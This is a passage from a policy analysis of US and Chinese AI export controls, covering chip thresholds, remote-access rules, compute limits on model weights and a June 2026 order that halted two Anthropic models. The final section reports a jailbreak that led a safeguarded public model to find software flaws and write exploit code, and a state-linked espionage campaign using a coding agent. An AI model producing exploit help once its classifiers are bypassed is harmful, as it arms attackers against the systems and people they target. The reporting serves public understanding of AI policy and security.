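Memory bandwidth is how quickly a chip moves data in and out of its memory. It matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip rereads the model's weights for every few characters it produces. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 19 percent more memory bandwidth, so it is good for running models but poor for training them. TPP doesn't measure bandwidth, so the government had a sound technical reason to look beyond TPP, but it published neither a new limit nor an analysis. It told Nvidia only that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took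 a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

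A group of former officials and policy experts called the reversal a strategic mistake, citing how well the H20 runs models. Lawyers questioned whether the payment was legal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Neither the H20 nor the published thresholds changed between April and July, so any supercomputer risk the chip posed in April remained in July. Lutnick argued that dependence on American chips and access to magnets were worth the risk. That could be right, but it is a judgment about trade and strategy, not a correction of a technical mistake. Miller & Chevalier describe a wider move in this period toward using export controls as a foreign policy tool.

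Lutnick also assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise buy Chinese chips. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US equipment controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than 14 to 16 nanometers. But making a small phone processor does not prove that SMIC can make large AI chips in the quantities Chinese developers want.

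### The H200: from refusal to case-by-case review

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaces the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and was already on sale in the United States. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

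- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

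The limits are just high enough to admit two particular chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were a generation old by then. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,912, less than half a percent below the limit of 21,000. The preamble to the rule names both chips as examples, but it does not explain how BIS derived the numbers, assess foreign availability or describe what the Chinese military could do with such chips. In 2022, by contrast, BIS had set the limit just low enough to include the A100 in the controls.

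The new review policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's data center in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. A tariff the administration announced at the same time helps explain why the policy covers only exports from the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff covers chips at the same performance thresholds. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so it has to enter the United States for testing, and the government can collect the 25 percent tariff on import instead of charging for a license.

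BIS said the change was necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI and expected about 100 more license applications a year. The administration argued more broadly, as it had for the H20, that sales bring in revenue for American companies and keep Chinese developers on American technology. Trump was still making this case in November 2026, when he said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

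Critics argued that selling H200s to China would reduce American supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organization, pointed out that the H200 and the newer B200 use the same kind of memory. It estimated that every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. That is 2.7 billion TPP delayed for every 1.58 billion exported, or 1.7 times as much. The estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production at all. The condition on factory capacity does not mention memory, but the ban on delaying American orders would apply if BIS could trace a late B200 to an H200 sale.

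The volume cap could also restrict sales. IFP cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia could ship that many only after sending four million to American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that China gets much better chips than before, which the cap does not change, and that the conditions will be hard to enforce. A laboratory can confirm a chip's speed before export, but BIS depends on the Chinese buyer to report who is using it afterwards.

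### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot get a license for a chip can rent time on one in another country. For years BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside its regulations, because nothing is shipped to the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give BIS authority over such access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it had not become law by November.

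On May 31, 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they need a license to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023. In July, BIS eased its rules for exports to the United Arab Emirates. Most advanced chips still need a license, but BIS presumes approval, and chips for certain named recipients need none.

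The November 2026 rule on remote access goes much further. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

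Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings. An H100 or H200 is rated at 15,824, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 758 of them. This is close to TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Just 334 B200s exceed the limit. As with the computer limits of the 1990s, a fixed limit will apply to smaller customers as hardware improves.

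DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million aggregate TPP, nearly three times the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take around five months on the 758 H800s that fit under the limit. The limit would therefore slow but not stop a company training a model of that size on rented chips without a license.

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. That exception was capped at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The two numbers measure different things, because the exception covered chips delivered in a year and the new threshold covers capacity that restricted companies can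 use.

BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. It adds up capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share work as if they were one. It also counts access through an intermediary, such as a Singapore firm that trains a model for a Chinese company. If a data center's operator will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. And if a data center starts serving restricted companies above the limit after its chips arrive, the change needs a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this can bring chips already installed abroad under a new control.

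It seems a Chinese company could still get around the rules by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers. This would suit running a model for many users better than a single large training run, which needs fast links between all the chips.

Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for a user, if the exporter reports the arrangement. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the preamble gives operators of these systems only 90 days before they too need a license. Katten advises companies to check before relying on the exception.

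The rule also requires a license for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on to prohibited users. Recipients with headquarters or parent companies in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports monthly. The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

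### Who wrote the rule, and on what authority

BIS presented the November rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the computing power of chips they could not buy without a license. This fits the purpose of the earlier limits, but the legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then acted without it.

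BIS also broadly interpreted an older rule that requires a license for chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports BIS's position that the rule had always covered chips the entity bought for use elsewhere, and chips in a data center where the entity remotely used more than half the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. So a company that had relied on the earlier advice about cloud services could learn in 2026 that BIS considered it to have been in violation since 2023.

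BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

The dispute behind the statement, which had become public days earlier, concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and was accused of shipping some to China. Megaspeed said there was no evidence of such exports. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that his department, State and Defense had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control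 list, but that "Commerce has the pen". Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid worsening relations with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving his ties to Megaspeed's head.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already described the rule as nearly finished, and a 132-page rule takes more than a few days to write.

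The rule's form also does not show that officials found an emergency. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies, but the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS skip prior comment whether or not a matter is urgent. BIS had used the same power in January to loosen the controls on the H200.

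The 90-day deadline leaves little time for the ordinary procedure. The rule took effect on November 19, so data centers over the limit need a license by February 17, 2027, about four weeks after public comments close. A disputed application can take 90 days. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to a data center that has applied but has no license by the deadline.

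## Can training compute mark out the models to control?

In January 2025 BIS extended its thresholds from chips to the models trained on them. The new limit was 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. That number came from a rule about reporting, not exports. BIS never enforced the limit and removed it in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own control with the same number.

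### Why regulators count operations

Governments worry about a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. They can test for those only after the model exists, and the results depend heavily on how well the testers do their job. Before training begins, a developer already knows roughly how many operations it will take (the training compute), because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months.

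A large run is also hard to hide. If H100 chips run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running 30,000 H100s for a little over three months. The chips alone would draw about 21 megawatts. A Chinese company limited to the roughly 758 H100s it can rent under the November 2026 rule on remote access would need more than ten years.

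The last reason is that models have tended to improve as developers used more compute to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the control on models, attributed progress partly to increases in computing power and training data, both of which leading developers had increased by many orders of magnitude in a decade. Researchers have found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls quite regularly as compute grows, but they have found no such relationship for particular dangerous skills.

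President Biden introduced the figure of 10^26 in an executive order on October 30, 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more operations than that, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23. The order did not explain how either number was derived. The research organization Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. Biden's general limit was about five times higher, so it probably covered no model then on sale. By contrast, the chip limit BIS had set a year earlier was just below Nvidia's A100, so it covered a chip already on sale.

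President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but others had already adopted its compute threshold. California also uses it in SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the label, and the European Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold. Neither the American order nor the European law required permission to export a model.

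### What BIS controlled in ECCN 4E091

BIS created that requirement a week before Biden left office, in a new control list entry, 4E091. The entry covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Exporting them to any country required a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the weights because they are the expensive part of a model and the easiest to copy. Basic model designs are often public or can be worked out, but a thief with the weights gets the result of the whole training run and can send it anywhere instantly. A license requirement lets officials insist on good security wherever a company stores its weights abroad, though it doesn't stop a thief. BIS also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide.

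A license exception covered exports to companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, unless the company's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside that group and the United States. Applications to export elsewhere, including to India and Brazil as well as China, faced a presumption of denial.

BIS placed no new restriction on using a model remotely. A Brazilian company could still query a controlled model on a server in Texas through an application programming interface (API), and needed a license only to receive the model's weights.

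Two additions dealt with models trained by or for foreigners. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new foreign direct product rule for weights. Rules of this type bring items made abroad with American technology under US control. BIS also warned American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The 10^26 limit also affected chip sales. Before a company in an allied country could receive advanced chips under the license exception, it had to certify that it would not rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a 4E091 model.

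BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in line with its general practice of not controlling published technology. The result looks odd, because a developer could publish its weights without a license but needed one to store unpublished weights in a guarded data center in India. The exemption made more sense together with a second one, which covered closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. Requiring a license for those models would protect very little when anyone could download a better one.

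Under the second exemption in 4E091, publishing a strong enough model would raise the floor for control without any action by BIS. Computer exporters, by contrast, had to wait for officials to accept that a product was widely available.

BIS also needed a rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it a little more on its own documents. The bank's private version has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but the public model already has almost all of its abilities. BIS therefore controlled such a version only if the additional training exceeded 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the original amount, whichever was higher. Here the limit is 2 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 percent of the original amount. The bank could add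 10^24 operations without making its version subject to the control, but a company that added 5 × 10^25 and kept the result private would need a license to export it.

That left a lot of room, since 10^25 operations is about three times as many as DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model from scratch. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more permissive still, at least on paper. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

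### How a new open model would release a closed one

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, which are the individual learned numbers in the weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

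Take a closed American model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26.

This is 20 percent over the limit, so the developer needs a license to send the weights to a data center in Brazil, and BIS will presumably refuse it.

Suppose another company publishes the weights of a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. Training it took 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If training compute measures a model's power, the effective limit rises from 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^26, and the closed model, though unchanged, can go to Brazil without a license. A third model, at 3 × 10^26, stays under control until someone publishes one trained with more compute.

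A foreign company, such as a Chinese developer, could raise the American threshold by publishing a model, just as a foreign satellite operator can move an American satellite into a less restricted tier by selling sharper pictures. But the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of how good a model is. A wasteful developer could publish a mediocre model trained with an enormous amount of compute, and so lift the controls on much better closed models trained with less.

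In January 2025 the floor set by open-weight models was still below 10^26 operations. The largest well-documented open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The floor would have made no difference until someone released an open-weight model trained with more than two and a half times as much compute.

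### A control that nobody had to obey

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that three days before the deadline, BIS announced that its enforcement officials would not apply the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that BIS promised a replacement.

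The announcement had little to do with model weights. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Most opposition came from chipmakers and from countries that objected to limits on their chip purchases. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI.

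When BIS formally removed the framework in November 2026, it said the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. Entry 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months and had not blocked any exports. Its history therefore provides no evidence of whether a compute limit on weights would have slowed anyone down or how many licenses it would have required.

### China's draft: compute, size or rank

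On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

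The entry on large models covers more than weights. It includes important checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, as well as source code, model designs, and techniques for training a model or running it faster. This technology would need a license if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
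- its "能力达到全球领先水平", meaning that its capabilities have reached a globally leading level.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the note that explains the leading-level test. A model qualifies if it ranks in the world's top 10 in public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese or foreign testing organizations and large industrial platforms. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide call volume, safety, training efficiency "or others" (等), which leaves the list open. A weak but popular model might therefore qualify on call volume alone. The ministries name no ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree.

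No Chinese model is known to meet the compute test. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's figures as of October 20, puts the largest Chinese training runs at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. But four Chinese models meet the parameter test: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The two tests give such different results because of a design called mixture of experts. A model with this design has many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In the formula, N counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If it had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many. Chinese developers are short of chips, and this design lets them build large models with less computing.

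The table applies the formula to five models, two of them invented.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above EU's 10^25? | At least 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
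| Evo 2, a model of DNA | 40 billion | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Invented mixture of experts | 95 billion | 2.4 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invented closed model from the example above | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |

Parameter count is also easier for an enforcement agency to check than training compute. An inspector with a copy of the weights can count the parameters, but would need the developer's records to find out how much compute was used in training. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could build a model with just under 2 trillion, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under two chip limits.

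The parameter limit may also soon be outdated. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others already have models of around 1 trillion parameters, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion. Unless the ministries raise the limit, it will soon cover ordinary flagship models. A top 10 avoids this problem, since it always contains ten models. But the ranking test lacks the main advantage of a compute limit, because nobody can know a model's rank before it is tested or its call volume before people use it.

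The draft also has separate entries for models trained on sensitive data. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not be exported, and those trained on "important data" would need a license unless an exception applied, such as when the data is lawfully public. The Straits Times describes the important-data and parameter conditions as parts of one test, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats them as separate grounds for control, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a license even if its developer had used no sensitive data.

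### What happens to Chinese open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the effect on foreigners depends mainly on how the ministries treat publication. The Commerce Ministry explained its approach in a question-and-answer statement, which the news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would receive automatic licenses, which the ministry said would in effect let exporters proceed as soon as they file ("即报即出").

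The ministry would also exclude APIs, apps, online software services and small versions that run on a user's device from the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installing it on the developer's own cloud, would get a license automatically. A Chinese company licensing a closed model to a foreign cloud provider would therefore face the strictest review.

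This is close to the American approach, since BIS also did not restrict remote use. The rules on publication differ, though. An American developer could publish weights of any size without asking, while a Chinese developer above a threshold would have to file first. If Beijing keeps its promise, filing is a small burden for a developer. But officials would learn from the filings which models are about to leave the country, and the filing step would be an obvious place to add a delay later.

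The rules could affect releases even before they are final. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds quickly, while publication still puts them outside the controls. But Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses, which build products on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, can't be sure the next versions will be as easy to get.

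The catalogue was still a draft on November 17, 2026, two days after the comment period closed, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. One part of the announcement was already binding. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that this includes exports already under way. Registration applies when a company:

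- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad, which the law firm takes to include licensing model weights;
- passes into foreign ownership or control;
- meets any other condition the Commerce Ministry specifies.

The ministry says registration is meant to help it learn what companies are exporting and to prevent risks. Registration is not a license, and exporters must decide for themselves whether they are covered. It's unclear whether an open-weight release counts, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

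ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system. Beijing has made companies report immediately while it takes longer to decide which exports to restrict. This is less strict than the immediate license requirement that BIS imposed on imagery software in 2020, and it gives officials data on actual exports before they set a threshold. GAO repeatedly found that American computer controls lacked such data.

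### The case against compute as a measure

Developers keep learning to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace has continued, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in November 2026, with a range of about 6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25.

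A regulator who wants to keep covering the same abilities would have to lower the limit every year. But chips are getting cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and a regulator who wants to cover only a few leading developers would have to raise it. Officials who controlled computers in the 1990s mostly had to decide how fast to raise the limit, whereas with training compute there are good arguments both for raising it and for lowering it.

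Distillation makes the problem worse. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can pick up much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. It reported that the version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a number of mathematics and coding tests. Fine-tuning on that scale uses far fewer than the 10^25 operations at which BIS would have controlled it. And since BIS did not restrict API access, a foreign company could have collected a controlled American model's answers and trained on them without receiving its weights.

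The count also leaves out computing done after training, although a model can do better if it spends more computing on each answer. OpenAI showed this in September 2024 with o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it replies. Two buyers of the same weights can therefore get quite different abilities from them, depending on how many chips they have. This partly supports the chip controls, because someone who steals the weights still needs hardware to get the most out of them.

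The most serious gap concerns small specialized models. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts make weapons, but such models usually take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Evo 2, which scientists at the Arc Institute and their partners trained on DNA from across the tree of life and published in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because they were worried about misuse. Evo 2 exceeded the threshold of 10^23 that Biden had set for biological models in 2023, but BIS did not include that threshold in 4E091.

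*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes from problems like these that governments' current use of the thresholds is shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute limits accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer review, then use better evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which precautions each model needs. A first filter has to be cheap, usable early and difficult to evade, but it can be wrong about some models if the next step corrects the mistakes.

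How accurate a compute threshold must be depends on what happens to models above it. Under Biden's order, a developer whose harmless model crossed 10^26 operations had to send the government a report. In Europe, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest its classification. Under 4E091, a developer would have faced a presumption of denial when exporting the model's weights to most of the world, and BIS provided no test for showing that the model was safe. BIS used a number suited to initial screening as the main criterion for refusing an export. The floor for open-weight models corrected this only where somebody had already published the weights of a stronger model.

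China's draft would cover some models that a compute limit would miss, but all three of its tests concern size or standing rather than danger. That fits a policy of protecting valuable technology as well as security. ChinaTalk interprets the large-model entry mainly as protection for intellectual property. Separate entries cover dangerous uses. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require licenses for some AI tools that find software vulnerabilities.

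A filter can also fail by letting through a dangerous model that nobody then examines. Lowering the general limit to 10^23 operations would catch Evo 2, but also a great many ordinary language models, all of which the agency would have to review. Biden's separate limit for biological models required less review work, but it works only for dangers that officials have already thought of, and only where the training data reveals the model's purpose. If a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^26 operations became unexpectedly good at breaking into computers, neither limit would catch it, and only testing the model would reveal the problem.

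## How were export controls used to stop a released model in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around one model's safeguards and feared that foreign intelligence services could exploit the models. They were not applying a limit on training compute or any other published threshold. They withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

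### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that might help a hacker. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from getting dangerous help.

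The government knew the release was coming. American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic did not legally need that approval, because Executive Order 14409, issued a week before the release, had made such reviews voluntary.

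On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that his company's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Friday morning the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were discussing what to do.

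The two sides disagree about the next few hours. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, a senior White House official said the controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to the company said that officials had not begged, but had only demanded that it take the models down within 90 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that this demand came at 1 p.m., which would put the deadline at 2:30. The formal letter arrived at 5:21, so the two sides could have kept talking for nearly three hours after the deadline, and both accounts may be partly true. During the calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he did not agree to withdraw the model.

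In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

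The order was an "is informed" letter, and Commerce published nothing about it in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review. The public learned of the order that evening because Anthropic announced it and reporters had heard about the letter.

### Why Americans lost access too

For export purposes, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organization incorporated outside the US. An AI company can often tell which country a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality. A German engineer working in Texas is a foreign person but looks the same online as an American colleague in the same office. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

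Many people also use models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents can all send requests to a model through an API. Anthropic may know which company is paying for a request but not which employee typed it. The American firm Legion LegalTech, for example, ran its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed every such customer to identify its American users that same evening, and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

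The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that keeping foreign staff away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

### The government's case for speed

Much of the government's case came from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had restricted an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, saying the model could do great harm in the wrong hands. Fable 5 belonged to the same class, and Anthropic considered it safe to sell because of its safeguards. If anyone could get around them, the public would have abilities that the company had thought too dangerous to release. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and they could not understand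 why he would not take the model down while Anthropic fixed a known weakness.

A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same, and held that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

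Foreign use was a further concern. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recalls Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a Semafor report that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the new bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

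Officials said they had first sought a voluntary withdrawal and did not want the order to last long. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return as soon as possible. A public model with a working bypass is dangerous for as long as it stays online, and customers who lose it for a few weeks can usually switch to another model.

That argument is serious, and the speed of the June order was consistent with it. The order stopped the models the same day, whereas some of the Gulf weapons that Secretary Pompeo declared urgent in 2019 were not due for delivery until the following year. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the bypass gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

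Amazon's researchers had phrased requests in a way that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that at least eight could write the exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, a foreign military could get everything the bypass provided from a Chinese company.

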